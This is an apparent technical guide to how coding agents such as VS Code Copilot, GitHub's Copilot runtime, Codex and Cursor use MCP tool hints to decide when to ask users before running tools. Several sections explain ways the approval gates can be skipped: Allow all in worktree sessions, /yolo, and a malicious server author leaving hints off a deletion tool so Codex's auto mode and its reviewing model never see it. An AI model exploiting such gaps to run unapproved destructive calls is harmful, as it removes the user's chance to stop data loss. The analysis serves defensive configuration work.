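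Organisations can require manual approval for particular tools through device management, and can block whole permission levels, which appear greyed out in the menu. They can also set the default level for new Copilot sessions, but members can switch to any other level the organisation permits. An administrator who wants prompts to stay on therefore needs to block the looser levels as well as set a strict default.

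Since version 1.142, administrators have been able to keep the Local harness available temporarily and stop VS Code from moving people to Copilot. Microsoft tells them to review the security consequences first, because Local doesn't enforce permission and sandbox rules that exist only in the newer runtime. A company that keeps Local for its documented use of hints could therefore lose some of its central controls. Version 1.143 added a setting that prohibits the Local, Claude and Codex harnesses.

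It is better to remove a tool that nobody should use than to rely on an approval prompt. The Copilot harness's configuration file has a `tools` field for each server, which filters the tools that a session can use. In Microsoft's example, the field contains an asterisk, which allows all of the server's tools. Listing only the three other tools should make `delete_project` unavailable, regardless of its hints or how permissive the session is.

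### Allow all and worktree sessions

Each Copilot session has a permission level. The default, "Manual permissions", uses the saved approvals and settings described above and prompts the user about everything they don't cover. "Allow all" runs every tool call without confirmation. "Assisted permissions" is between the two and uses a model to judge each call.

The names of the permission levels have changed within the year. In April, GitHub (2026) announced them as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, for both local and Copilot CLI sessions. Autopilot is still a permission level in the Local harness, but in the Copilot harness it is now a separate mode, which approves all tools, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work.

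Microsoft's descriptions conflict over a tool that the user has barred from automatic approval. Microsoft says that setting "always" requires manual approval, but also says Allow all runs all tool calls without asking. Allow all probably overrides the setting, because Microsoft describes Manual permissions as the level that uses the tool approval settings. Avoiding Allow all is therefore safer for anyone who depends on a prompt before `delete_project`, even with the setting in place.

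A session can use Allow all without the user choosing it. In the Agents window, VS Code's separate interface for managing sessions, the agent can work in a *worktree*, a second working copy of the project's files managed by the version-control program Git. Worktree sessions always use Allow all. This is reasonable for code, since the agent's edits stay out of the user's own folder until someone merges them. But a worktree doesn't copy the outside services that the agent can reach through MCP. If the agent calls `delete_project` from a worktree, VS Code doesn't ask the user first, and the tracker deletes the real project.

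Sandboxing wouldn't prevent the deletion in this example either, because it happens on the tracker's server, which a sandbox on the user's machine doesn't control. VS Code's sandbox restricts the agent's terminal commands even under Allow all, but Microsoft notes that it doesn't cover every tool.

Users can also turn off prompts in every workspace with `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`. Typing `/yolo` turns them off for a single session, and `/disableYolo` restores the default level.

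### The sample tracker in both harnesses

With the tracker's original hints and a session in an ordinary folder, the documented rules lead to these results before each call:

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, default permissions, nothing saved | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Copilot, Manual permissions, nothing saved | Unclear | Probably asks | Probably asks | Probably asks |
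| Local, whole server approved | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Local, whole server approved, `delete_project` barred from auto-approval | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| Copilot, Allow all | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The Local harness asks the user before running `export_report` only if it treats a missing `readOnlyHint` as false, as MCP requires. Microsoft doesn't say that it does, but it probably does, because the early accounts describe prompts before every MCP tool.

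None of the four tools should trigger a second prompt in Local, because three of them set `openWorldHint` to false and `export_report` sets no hints. If the tracker became public and its author changed `openWorldHint` to true on `search_issues`, Local would still run the search without asking, but it would prompt the user before passing the results to the model.

The tracker's author could settle the unclear entry by comparing `search_issues` with and without `readOnlyHint` in a new Copilot session with Manual permissions. Microsoft advises authors to verify a real tool call in the Copilot product they are targeting. To repeat the test in Local, the author may have to add the server again, because Local reads `.vscode/mcp.json` in the project folder and Copilot reads `.mcp.json`. However, VS Code can forward some Local entries to Copilot.

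## GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the cost of a missing hint

The Copilot harness in Visual Studio Code shares its runtime with GitHub's own agents. A 2026 bug report, issue 2483 in the public repository for GitHub's MCP server (`github-mcp-server`), describes how that runtime handles `readOnlyHint` in more detail than Microsoft's or GitHub's product documentation. According to the issue, the approval gate in the "Coding Agent runtime" lets an MCP call run without asking the user only if the tool's `readOnlyHint` is exactly true. Users were getting approval prompts for GitHub tools that only read data.

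The coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, runs on GitHub's servers. A developer assigns it an issue, and it proposes a code change in a pull request.

### From a missing hint to a prompt

The issue cites the file for each step that turns a missing hint into a prompt:

1. The runtime reads the tool's annotations with a function called `extractMCPToolAnnotations`, which accepts `readOnlyHint` only if it is a genuine true-or-false value. If the hint is missing, or if the server sends the text "true" in quotation marks, the result is `undefined`, the programming language's marker for an absent value.
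2. The code that prepares the call runs `toolConfig.readOnly ? true : false`. This expression gives false for `undefined`, so the missing value becomes an ordinary false.
3. The permission gate checks whether `request.readOnly === true`. It isn't, so the gate asks the user.

After the second step, the gate treats an unlabelled tool the same as one labelled as a write, which matches the protocol's default. The issue mentions no check of the other three hints, so a tool that adds a comment presumably gets the same prompt as one that deletes a project.

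The issue's file references make it strong evidence about the code its author examined. But the runtime's code is in a different repository, and GitHub may have changed it since.

### How a retired name can lose its hint

The issue's example is `get_review`, an old name for a tool that GitHub has since merged into `pull_request_read`. In the April 2026 talk *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, Morrow, the server's lead developer, recalled that its tool list had grown to more than 100 entries. The definitions were filling the model's context window before it had done anything. In October 2025, GitHub combined its pull request tools into fewer, more powerful ones, and later that month it did the same for its issue tools. For example, `create_issue` and `update_issue` became `issue_write`, which takes the operation as an input.

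The new names separate reading from writing, so `readOnlyHint` can still be accurate for each combined tool. `destructiveHint` is harder to set for a tool like `sub_issue_write`, which can add, reorder or remove sub-issues.

The server still accepts some of the old names through an alias table, which routes a call for `get_review` to `pull_request_read`, a tool correctly marked read-only. But the gate runs before the call reaches the server. If the runtime's definition of `get_review` has no annotations, the gate prompts the user, even though the tool that would run is marked read-only.

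This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the issue's wording is only that an aliased tool "may be exposed without annotations". The requested fix is for each alias to inherit the annotations of the tool that replaced it.

The gate prompted correctly under its own rule, because it never received a `readOnlyHint` of true. The user still got a needless question and had no way of knowing that a renamed tool caused it.

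### Why GitHub kept the strict rule

The quickest fix would have been to treat a tool with a missing hint as read-only. The issue records an agreement with the runtime team that this was wrong because it "would over-grant". The fix would have stopped the prompts for `get_review`, but it would also have let a deletion tool run without asking the user if its author had forgotten the annotations. The same gate also handles tools from other companies' servers.

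If a hint is forgotten, the user has to make an extra click under the strict rule but could lose a project under the lenient one. OpenAI's Codex treats some missing hints in the opposite way.

GitHub therefore left it to its server's developers to supply the hints. The tasks in the issue are to audit every registered tool, apply the fix for aliases, and add an automated check that forces developers to choose true or false for each new tool. This arrangement suits GitHub because it controls both the server and the runtime. Someone using another company's unannotated server has to wait for its author to add the hint or keep answering the prompts.

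Needless prompts are a problem too. According to Morrow, GitHub's server received about seven million tool calls a week, so one unlabelled tool could interrupt many people. Alan-Jowett, a Copilot CLI user, asked it to find out why a pull request was failing, got more than a dozen approval prompts in a row, and called the result "authorization fatigue". The steps included GitHub calls and local file reads, so missing hints can't account for all of the prompts and may not have caused any. But someone who has just approved a dozen harmless reads is less likely to look closely at the next request, which might be a deletion.

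### The check for missing hints

On 17 May 2026, jluocsa proposed the automated check in pull request 2486, *test(github): enforce explicit ReadOnlyHint on every mcp.Tool literal* (2026). An existing test checked that each tool had an annotations object, but it could not detect whether the developer had set `readOnlyHint`.

The difficulty comes from Go, the language GitHub's server is written in. A Go `bool` is always true or false, and defaults to false if the programmer doesn't set it. At runtime, an omitted `ReadOnlyHint` is therefore identical to a deliberate `ReadOnlyHint: false`. Go programmers can avoid this by using a pointer, which can also be empty, but the MCP development kit for Go uses a plain `bool` for this hint.

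The new test instead parses the source code into a *syntax tree*, a structured representation of the program's text, and finds every tool definition. If a definition lacks annotations that explicitly set `ReadOnlyHint`, the test fails and lists the file, line and tool name so that the developer can add the missing hint before release.

All 97 tool registrations passed. To check that the test could fail, jluocsa removed the hint from `issue_read`, and the test reported the exact line. After a review, jluocsa extended the test to cover files that import the MCP kit under another name and definitions that list values without naming the fields.

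Pull request 2486 was still open in late May, but a collaborator copied its commits into pull request 2568, SamMorrowDrums's *OSS release prep* (2026), and merged that on 29 May. GitHub's *toolvalidation* (2026), the package that contains the check, came out the same day in version 1.1.2. SamMorrowDrums had made the check reusable so that the separate codebase for GitHub's hosted server could run it too, and planned a follow-up pull request to add it there.

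The check confirms that a hint is present, but not that it is correct. If a developer sets the read-only hint to false on a tool that only reads data, the tool passes the check and users still get prompts. A write tool wrongly marked as read-only also passes, and the agent then runs it without asking the user.

The check doesn't cover the alias problem either. jluocsa considered both the audit and the alias request already satisfied because all 97 registrations set the hint. That shows the current definitions are complete, so the prompts more likely came from the alias route or an older version of the server. It doesn't show that `get_review` inherits the annotations of `pull_request_read`. Neither pull request changed production code, so if the aliases were losing their hints, these changes didn't fix it.

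### Copilot cloud agent, Copilot CLI and the Copilot SDK

The Copilot SDK, a kit for building applications around Copilot's agent, exposes the same runtime as the cloud agent and Copilot CLI (GitHub, *Copilot SDK in public preview*, 2026). Each product can still handle permission requests in its own way, so their approval rules may differ. The SDK became generally available in June, and GitHub began moving it to Microsoft in October.

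The cloud agent's behavior seems to contradict the bug report. GitHub warns in its setup guide that once a repository administrator has configured an MCP server, Copilot "will not ask for your approval" before using the server's tools. The prompts in the issue probably appeared in an interactive product built on the same runtime, though the issue doesn't name one.

For the cloud agent, the administrator makes the decision in advance by listing the permitted tools in the server's configuration. GitHub strongly recommends listing specific read-only tools, and suggests checking the server's documentation or code to see which tools it offers. An asterisk permits every tool, including any that delete data.

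Copilot CLI is interactive, so the strict rule could well apply there. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says that the CLI automatically allows read-only operations, such as searches, file reads and certain shell commands, and asks before potentially destructive ones. The page doesn't mention MCP hints, so users can't tell from it whether `readOnlyHint: true` prevents a prompt.

A CLI user can approve an MCP tool once, for the session, or for the current repository or folder. Command-line options can allow or deny individual tools by name. A deny rule overrides both saved approvals and `--allow-all`, so a user can let the agent run everything except `delete_project`.

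In scripts, a missing hint could stop the work entirely. *Unable to use --allow-tool iot-local-debug*, a bug report about version 0.0.414 of the CLI, describes a run in which nobody could answer a prompt. The CLI refused an MCP call because it "could not request permission from user", although the user had allowed the server on the command line. The same option worked in an interactive session. The tool generated a pair of cryptographic keys, so the call wasn't read-only. But if the CLI uses the strict gate, it would presumably refuse a read-only tool without its hint in the same way.

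GitHub's *Copilot CLI SDK for Go* (2026), the reference for an April preview version, requires the application's developer to supply a function that approves or denies each tool call. For MCP tools, the request passed to this function can include a `ReadOnly` field, so the developer could reproduce the strict gate in a few lines of code. GitHub's introductory example approves every call regardless of this field.

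The SDK also has a separate set of details for user prompts, which includes the tool's name, title and inputs but omits `ReadOnly`. An application that displays only these details can't show the user whether the server's author labelled the tool read-only.

Developers can set `SkipPermission` to true on tools they write themselves, which then run without a permission prompt. This avoids the question of trust that comes with MCP hints, because the same developer labels the tool and builds the application that relies on the label.

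### Read-only mode removes the tools

GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which is a stronger control than an approval prompt. In this mode, the server leaves every write tool out of the list it sends to the host, so those tools never reach the agent.

Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a July test of the mode. The author built the server, started it in read-only mode and requested its tool list, which didn't include `create_repository`. When the author called that tool anyway, the server returned an "unknown tool" error, so read-only mode blocked the direct call as well as hiding the tool.

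Classmethod's excerpt from the source code shows that the server's filter keeps a tool only if it has annotations and its `ReadOnlyHint` is true. In this mode, the filter would therefore remove a read tool that lacks the hint, whereas the runtime's gate would let the user approve it. The filter would also keep a write tool that a developer had wrongly marked as read-only.

The Classmethod article recommends combining the mode with an access token that has limited permissions. The cloud agent already does this for GitHub's own server. By default, it connects with a token that can only read the current repository, so GitHub should reject a write even if a mislabelled tool attempts one.

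Morrow puts the mode's use at about 17% of users, the same figure as in the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog. It is unclear from either source what period the figure covers or whether it includes people who run the server on their own machines. The share is fairly high for an optional setting, since Morrow also says that most people never changed the server's defaults, even when that took only a small edit to a configuration file. His team responded by improving the defaults. A GitHub proposal for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents as automated repository tasks, goes further and would make read-only access the default, so anyone who needs write access would have to turn it on.

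### The four sample tools at the gate

The first row follows the rule in issue 2483. The second is based on the assumption that Copilot CLI uses the same rule. The last describes a hypothetical case in which the tracker's server has a read-only mode like GitHub's.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate, nothing saved | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
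| Copilot CLI in a script, nothing approved | Probably runs | Refuses | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| Cloud agent, all tools listed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Cloud agent, only `search_issues` listed | Runs | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Strict gate, server in read-only mode | Runs | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |

For `export_report`, the missing hint leads to a needless prompt in the first row, probably a failed call in the second and a missing tool in the last. Adding `readOnlyHint: true` would fix all three but make no difference in the cloud agent, where the administrator would have to add `export_report` to the list by name.

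The tracker's author could also create a new problem by renaming `search_issues` to `find_issues` and keeping the old name as an alias without annotations. The strict gate would then run a search without asking under the new name, but ask the user before running the same search under the old one.

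## Codex and tools that carry no hints

GitHub's agents ask the user about any tool that its author hasn't marked read-only. By contrast, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs an MCP tool in its `auto` approval mode unless the tool's hints give it a reason to ask. Since April 2026, missing hints haven't counted as a reason, so an author who marks a deletion tool as destructive can cause more prompts than one who leaves the hints out. OpenAI added a stricter mode, `writes`, in July, but users have to choose it.

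### ChatGPT apps and user-added servers

Codex gets most of its MCP tools from two places. It reaches the apps a user has connected in ChatGPT, such as Google Drive, through a built-in server called `codex_apps`. Users can also add their own servers with the command `codex mcp add` or by editing `config.toml`, the settings file that the terminal and editor versions of Codex share. Plugins can add servers too.

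Until February 2026, Codex's approval check for MCP tools applied only to apps. Calls to tools on any other server ran without Codex checking their hints. OpenAI removed that exception on 19 February in *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers (#11787)*, a change to Codex's public source code. A tool from a user-added server can now trigger the same kind of prompt as an app's tool, showing the server's name and a reason such as "may modify or delete data".

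Apps and user-added servers still have different settings. For apps, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes two switches that act on the hints. If a user sets `destructive_enabled` to false, Codex blocks every tool in the app that has `destructiveHint` set to true, and `open_world_enabled` does the same for `openWorldHint`. For user-added servers, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* lists no such switches, but users can allow or block tools by name with `enabled_tools` and `disabled_tools`.

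Blocking a tool by name is more dependable than using the app switches, which only block tools whose hint is set to true. A deletion tool without hints would get past `destructive_enabled = false`. This should seldom happen with an app from the directory that Codex shares with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's submission form rejects blank hints. User-added servers don't have to include hints, so Codex's rule for missing hints matters most for those servers.

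### The four approval modes

Every app and server has a default approval mode, and the user can override it for a single tool. As of September 2026, the Chinese edition of the sample configuration file, OpenAI's *示例配置*, lists four modes for apps:

| Mode | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| `auto` | Asks if the tool's hints signal certain risks |
| `prompt` | Asks whatever the hints |
| `writes` | Runs tools marked read-only, asks about the rest |
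| `approve` | Treats the tool as approved in advance |

The sample file uses `auto` as the general setting for apps.

Codex's `approve` setting appears to be less restrictive than `prompt`. OpenAI's example sets a browser-control server to `prompt` but makes an exception for one tool, `open`, by setting it to `approve`. That would be a strange exception if it made the tool harder to use. *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) describes `approve` differently, as blocking a tool unless the user has approved it beforehand.

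A separate setting, `approval_policy`, controls when Codex stops before running a command on the user's machine. Its default, `on-request`, lets the model decide when to ask. Setting it to `never` turns off approval prompts, including those for MCP tools, so a tool that needs approval can't get it from the user.

### What `auto` looks for in the hints

The exact conditions appear in a function of a few lines, which OpenAI rewrote in February 2026 in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*. Under that version, a call needs approval in either of these cases:

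- `destructiveHint` is true
- `readOnlyHint` is false and `openWorldHint` is true

The function compares each hint with an explicit value and never fills in the protocol's defaults. Under MCP, a missing `destructiveHint` means true, but the function doesn't count it as a match. If an author sets only `readOnlyHint`, and sets it to false, MCP's defaults make the tool destructive and open-world, yet the February code would run it without asking. The code would also run a tool without asking if `openWorldHint` is true and `readOnlyHint` is missing, because the second condition requires `readOnlyHint` to be explicitly false.

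The earlier version was even less strict. It asked the user only if `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false, so a tool marked destructive ran without a prompt if its author had omitted `readOnlyHint` or set it to true. The rewritten function gives the destructive label priority, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirmed in May that a tool with a destructive annotation needs approval even if it also has a read-only one.

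This is stricter than MCP, which gives `destructiveHint` no meaning on a read-only tool. The stricter rule is sensible because a tool with both labels has at least one wrong label, and a needless question does less harm than an unwanted deletion.

For other writes, `auto` is more permissive than most of the hosts with fixed rules. The sample tracker's `add_comment` changes data, but its author has marked it as non-destructive and closed-world, so neither condition applies and Codex posts comments without asking. If the author submitted the tracker to OpenAI's directory, `openWorldHint` should become true under OpenAI's definition. The tool would work the same way, but Codex would then ask before every comment unless the user had saved an approval.

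### Cancelled calls and the April exemption

Scripts and automated jobs start Codex with `codex exec`, usually with nobody present to answer a prompt. By April 2026, Codex was cancelling calls to simple user-added servers in these runs. The February function would have allowed calls to a tool without hints, so OpenAI had probably tightened the rule by then.

Pull request 16632 fixed the problem by letting tools without hints skip approval in `auto` mode. The exemption applies only if the server sends no annotations or an annotations object with every hint empty, so Codex may treat a tool with only some hints set more strictly than the February code did.

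The change was made because a developer who writes a small server for a script may not know that annotations exist. Without them, the old rule required one click from an interactive user, but it made the server useless in an unattended run, where nobody can click. The developer also added the server deliberately, which is some reason to trust it.

The same reasoning is weaker for interactive sessions, which the exemption also covers, because a user is there to answer and the tool might delete a project. OpenAI could have limited the exemption to unattended runs, or made unattended calls fail with an error telling the developer to set the tool to `approve`. Either would have kept the prompt for interactive users, though the error would still have broken scripts until developers changed the configuration.

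GitHub faced the same choice and kept its strict rule, but its engineers could add the missing hints to GitHub's own server, whereas OpenAI can't annotate the private servers its users write.

In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported running `codex exec` with the policy set to `never`. In both restricted sandbox modes, an MCP tool call started and then failed with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call", although no user had cancelled it. The same call succeeded in full-access mode, as did a direct request to the server without Codex. A search tool on a second server, for OpenAI's developer documentation, failed in the same way.

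This pattern suggests that the approval gate was at fault rather than either server. In the February code, the gate lets every call through in full-access mode before it reads any hints, which would explain why only that mode worked. But the report doesn't give the tools' annotations, and the version was a preview that may not have included the April fix. So the report, though good evidence that the problem occurred, is poor evidence about whether the exemption works.

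### More prompts for an honest label

Suppose three people write a server with the same `delete_project` tool and label it differently. With the server in `auto` or `writes` mode and no saved approvals, Codex treats them as follows:

| Labels on the deletion tool | `auto` | `writes` |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` true | Asks | Asks |
| None | Runs | Asks |
| `readOnlyHint` true, `destructiveHint` false | Runs | Runs |

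In `auto` mode, Codex asks the user before running a tool that its author labels as risky, but runs a tool with no hints without asking. The protocol's default is to assume that an unlabelled tool may be risky, so by that standard Codex asks too rarely, even though it is following its own rule.

In Codex, a malicious author can avoid the approval prompt for a deletion tool by leaving out its hints, which works as well as falsely marking the tool read-only. Leaving them out also avoids making a false statement that a reviewer or suspicious user could notice. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the optional model that answers approval requests in the user's place reviews only MCP tool calls that already need approval, so it doesn't check calls to this tool either.

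Labelling a read-only tool accurately has no drawback for its author. `search_issues` runs in `auto` mode with or without its hints, and `readOnlyHint: true` lets Codex make several calls to it at once. Other hosts, such as ChatGPT in developer mode, treat a tool without the hint as a write, so labelling it also saves their users prompts. Those hosts ask about a deletion tool whether or not its author labels it. An author who wanted as few prompts as possible across these products would therefore label the read-only tools and leave the dangerous ones unlabelled, which is close to the reverse of what users need. There is no evidence that authors have done this on purpose, and many leave hints out because they don't know about them.

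In `auto` mode, a user can allow a tool for the rest of the session, so an accurate `destructiveHint` may add only one prompt per session. That prompt still matters, because it may be the user's only chance to notice that the agent is about to delete something.

Codex's sandbox, like VS Code's, can't stop a deletion on the tracker's own computers, so it doesn't make up for Codex not asking the user. The reviewing model can't stop the deletion either if `auto` has already let the call through. These limits weaken the argument in Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a malicious server with false annotations can't get past Codex's protections if the user has properly configured the sandbox and the reviewing model.

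### Whether the exemption still holds

Most of the later evidence suggests that Codex still runs unannotated tools in `auto` mode, but none of it is as direct as the code. In May, a month after the fix, OpenAI's security guide described approval for app tools that advertise side effects and for tools that advertise a destructive annotation. A tool without hints advertises neither, so the wording is consistent with the exemption, but the guide doesn't mention missing hints.

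The best later source, Vaughan's article *The Writes Mode* on the changes of July 2026, contradicts itself about unannotated tools. His table shows that `auto` executes them, but elsewhere he writes that Codex falls back on MCP's defaults and treats them as needing approval. In April he had likewise warned server authors that a read-only tool without annotations would trigger prompts. The table agrees with pull request 16632. His general statements are accurate for `writes`, but they look like a summary of the MCP specification, which describes how hosts ought to read the hints.

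Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the rule in the release notes from late October to 18 November, when version 0.170.0 came out. This is weak evidence that the rule is unchanged, because the notes summarise large releases and OpenAI could have changed the rule between July and October.

A server author can test how a particular version of Codex treats tools without hints by creating two harmless tools that do the same thing, one without annotations and one with `destructiveHint` set to true. With the server in `auto` mode, a new interactive session and no saved approvals, Codex should ask only about the second. If it asks about both, OpenAI has returned to the cautious default of asking when hints are missing.

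### The `writes` mode

Before July, Codex had no setting that let it search freely but made it ask before changing anything. `auto` allowed some writes without asking, and `prompt` also asked before searches. On 7 July, OpenAI merged pull request 30482, which added a `writes` setting for this purpose. The setting shipped in version 0.144.0 two days later.

According to Vaughan's article on the mode, Codex makes the decision in three steps:

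1. If `destructiveHint` is true, it asks.
2. Otherwise, if `readOnlyHint` is true, it runs the call.
3. Otherwise, it asks.

An unannotated tool reaches the third step, so `writes` mode restores the protocol's cautious default. This is close to the strict gate in GitHub's runtime, but adds a check for tools with contradictory labels. Because its author correctly marked it as a write, `add_comment` needs approval in `writes` mode, although it runs without approval in `auto` mode.

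The mode also removes the options to save an approval for the session or permanently, so if Codex posts 20 comments, the user has to approve each one. This prevents a hasty approval of the first call from covering the next 19, but it could cause approval fatigue. A user who finds the comments harmless can set `add_comment` alone to `approve` and keep `writes` for the rest of the server.

The `writes` setting doesn't protect against a false `readOnlyHint`. If a malicious author has marked a deletion tool as read-only and not destructive, Codex runs it at the second step. MCP's trust rule suggests that the user should first say whether the server is trustworthy, but Codex doesn't require this. For a server from an unknown author, `prompt` is safer because it doesn't rely on the labels.

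Whether `writes` works for user-added servers is less certain. Vaughan's release guide shows it in a server's settings and recommends it there. OpenAI's May guide to MCP servers predates the mode and lists only the other three, while the September sample file shows `writes` only for apps. Vaughan's guide is not reliable on its own, because it misdescribes `approve` and tells readers to update Codex by installing a package under Anthropic's name. It is safer to test the mode with a harmless write tool before relying on it for user-added servers.

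### Saved approvals and calls that skip the gate

When Codex asks about a tool in `auto` mode, the user can allow the call once or allow the tool for the session. By July, some prompts also offered permanent approval. In the February code, Codex records each session approval by server, app ID (if there is one), and tool name. It doesn't include the tool's inputs, so a session approval for `delete_project` covers every project, as it does in ChatGPT's developer mode.

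Session approvals originally worked only for apps. The commit of 19 February extended them to tools without an app ID, including those on user-added servers, but Vaughan still described them as limited to apps in April.

Although OpenAI says that destructive tools *always* require approval, Codex can run one without showing the user a new prompt. In the February code, once Codex decides that a call needs approval, it looks for a saved approval and accepts the call if it finds one. The rule also doesn't apply in full-access mode. OpenAI describes `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, the command-line option that removes the sandbox, as removing approvals too.

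The effect of `approve` on a destructive tool is less clear. Vaughan writes that a destructive label forces a prompt in all four modes, which matches OpenAI's "always". But then the user couldn't approve such a tool in advance, which seems to be the purpose of `approve`. OpenAI's sample file sets a file-deletion tool in Google Drive to `approve` but also disables the tool, so the example doesn't show whether `approve` would skip the prompt.

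Codex sometimes asks the user for approval for reasons unrelated to a tool's hints. Matin's *add(core): arc_monitor (#13936)* added a safety monitor to the approval process for MCP calls. Codex sends the proposed call and the relevant parts of the conversation to an OpenAI service, which can have Codex ask the user or block the call. If a test of the hint rule gives a surprising result, repeating it with different inputs can help show whether the result comes from the hints.

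Since version 0.166.0, released on 29 October, Codex has preserved "acknowledged approval and permission settings" when a user resumes a conversation or branches off from it. The release note doesn't specify whether these include session approvals for MCP tools, so a new conversation is a better starting point for a test.

### Limits for administrators and shared projects

According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, an organisation's administrators can restrict the session's general policy by using `requirements.toml` to forbid settings such as `approval_policy = "never"`. They can also limit who or what reviews approval requests, so a company could require a person to answer them.

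If `auto` runs a tool without hints and raises no approval request, these limits have no effect because there is nothing to review. A company that wants a prompt before such a tool runs has to put the server in `writes` or `prompt` mode. Otherwise, it can remove the tool with `disabled_tools`.

A project can include its own settings, including MCP servers, in `.codex/config.toml`. Codex loads the file only if the user trusts the project. Trusting a project therefore means trusting its settings as well as its code, and those settings could add a server and, presumably, set all its tools to `approve`. Version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, fixed a weakness in this safeguard for unattended runs. `codex exec` now keeps a project's settings and servers disabled in an untrusted folder even if the user has allowed writing there, and the user has to add `--trust` to save a decision to trust the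 project.

### Parallel calls

Like Claude Code, Codex also uses `readOnlyHint` to decide which calls can run at the same time. Vaughan dates this to version 0.134.0, released on 26 May 2026. If the model requests several tools at once, Codex runs the ones marked read-only together and the others one after another. This scheduling doesn't exempt any tool from approval.

Before that, users could only set `supports_parallel_tool_calls` for a whole server, which makes every tool on it eligible to run in parallel. On the sample tracker, that would let two deletions run at the same time, or a deletion run during a search of the same project. With the hint, Codex can run several `search_issues` calls together and still keep the writes in order. If the user has turned on the server-wide setting, it overrides the hint.

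Vaughan illustrates the gain with calculated rather than measured times for three 500-millisecond searches and one 200-millisecond write. Run one after another, they take 1,700 milliseconds. He puts the new total at about 700, which assumes that the write waits for the searches to finish. But he also says that reads and writes don't wait for each other, which would make the total about 500. Either way, most of the saving comes from running the searches together.

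Codex runs calls to `export_report` one at a time because no hint marks the tool as read-only. Yet in `auto` mode it runs them without asking the user, as though the tool were harmless. The difference has a practical explanation, since running calls one at a time can only slow the work down, while asking for approval can stop an unattended run.

Parallel calls can be unsafe even when tools are labeled correctly. One search might depend on another, for instance by reading a cache that the other fills, and a rate-limited service might reject several requests sent at once. The hint doesn't cover either case, so the server's developer may have to omit `readOnlyHint`, even when it would be accurate, or change the server.

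### The four sample tools in each mode

The table applies to the tracker's original hints with no saved approvals. All rows except the last two are for an interactive session with the sandbox on. The `auto` rows are based on the February conditions and the April exemption. The `writes` row applies only if that mode works for the server.

| Setting | `search_issues` | `add_comment` | `delete_project` | `export_report` |
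|---|---|---|---|---|
| `auto` | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| `writes` | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `prompt` | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `approve` | Runs | Runs | Unclear | Runs |
| `auto`, tracker connected as an app, destructive tools blocked | Runs | Runs | Unavailable | Runs |
| `auto`, unattended run, policy set to `never` | Runs | Runs | Probably cancelled | Runs |
| Full access, no sandbox or approvals | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

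`auto` works well for this tracker because it prompts only before the deletion, and the unlabelled `export_report` is harmless. If the author had forgotten the hints on `delete_project` instead of `export_report`, the first row would contain no prompts, and the block in the fifth row would have no effect.

In an unattended run, `writes` would probably cancel `add_comment` and `export_report` as well as the deletion. Vaughan expects the run to wait for approval, but the forum report suggests that the calls would fail. A developer who needs the report in a nightly job could set `export_report` to `approve` or add `readOnlyHint: true` on the server. The hint would let the tool run in both `auto` and `writes` and make it eligible for parallel calls.

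## Cursor, Gemini CLI, Cline and other agents

Codex decides from a tool's hints unless the user chooses another mode. Many other coding agents decide from a list of tool names that the user or an administrator has approved, and the documentation for several of them doesn't mention risk hints. Gemini CLI, Docker Agent and goose read hints, but in Gemini CLI the hints take effect mostly through rules that the user writes.

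### Allowlists of tool names

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its owner, SpaceX, had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, according to DevOps.com, but its documentation on approvals and users' bug reports use the old name.

Cursor's *permissions.json reference* lists three run modes. In Allowlist mode, an MCP tool runs without approval if it matches an entry on the list. Run Everything needs no list, and in Auto-review a model judges the calls. Each allowlist entry has the form `server:tool`, with asterisks as wildcards. `tracker:search_issues` allows one tool, `tracker:*` allows every tool on that server, and `*:search_issues` allows any tool with that name on any server. The last pattern is risky because any other server can include a tool named `search_issues`.

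The reference doesn't mention hints, so an accurate `readOnlyHint` probably doesn't save the user a prompt in Allowlist mode.

An administrator's list takes priority over everything else. Cursor next uses the combined entries from two `permissions.json` files, one in the user's home folder and one in the project. A team can share approvals by committing the project file, but someone who downloads a stranger's project may also get its allowlist, which could contain `*:*`. The reference describes no step in which the user confirms the project's entries, whereas Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user trusts the folder. Cursor warns that its allowlists are a convenience and not a security guarantee.

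Cursor's command-line agent has separate settings, where the entry for the search tool would be `Mcp(tracker:search_issues)`. It also has a deny list, which Cursor checks before the allow list.

Visual Studio, Microsoft's older development environment (separate from VS Code), also asks by default. According to Microsoft's *Use MCP servers*, a new server's tools are off until the user enables them. Copilot then asks before running a tool, and the user can approve that tool for the session, for the current *solution* (a group of related projects) or for all future calls. Microsoft explains that Copilot asks because a tool might change files or data, but its guide doesn't exempt tools marked read-only.

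Other editors differ mainly in how specific users' approval rules can be. Zed's *tool permissions* describes rules that can approve a single tool, such as `mcp:github:create_issue`, block it or always require confirmation. Junie, the JetBrains coding agent, had only one MCP rule in January 2026. According to JetBrains, adding it to the allowlist let Junie run every MCP tool without asking, and users couldn't yet limit the rule to a particular server or tool. A Junie user who wanted to stop approving searches in the sample tracker would also have lost the prompt before `delete_project`.

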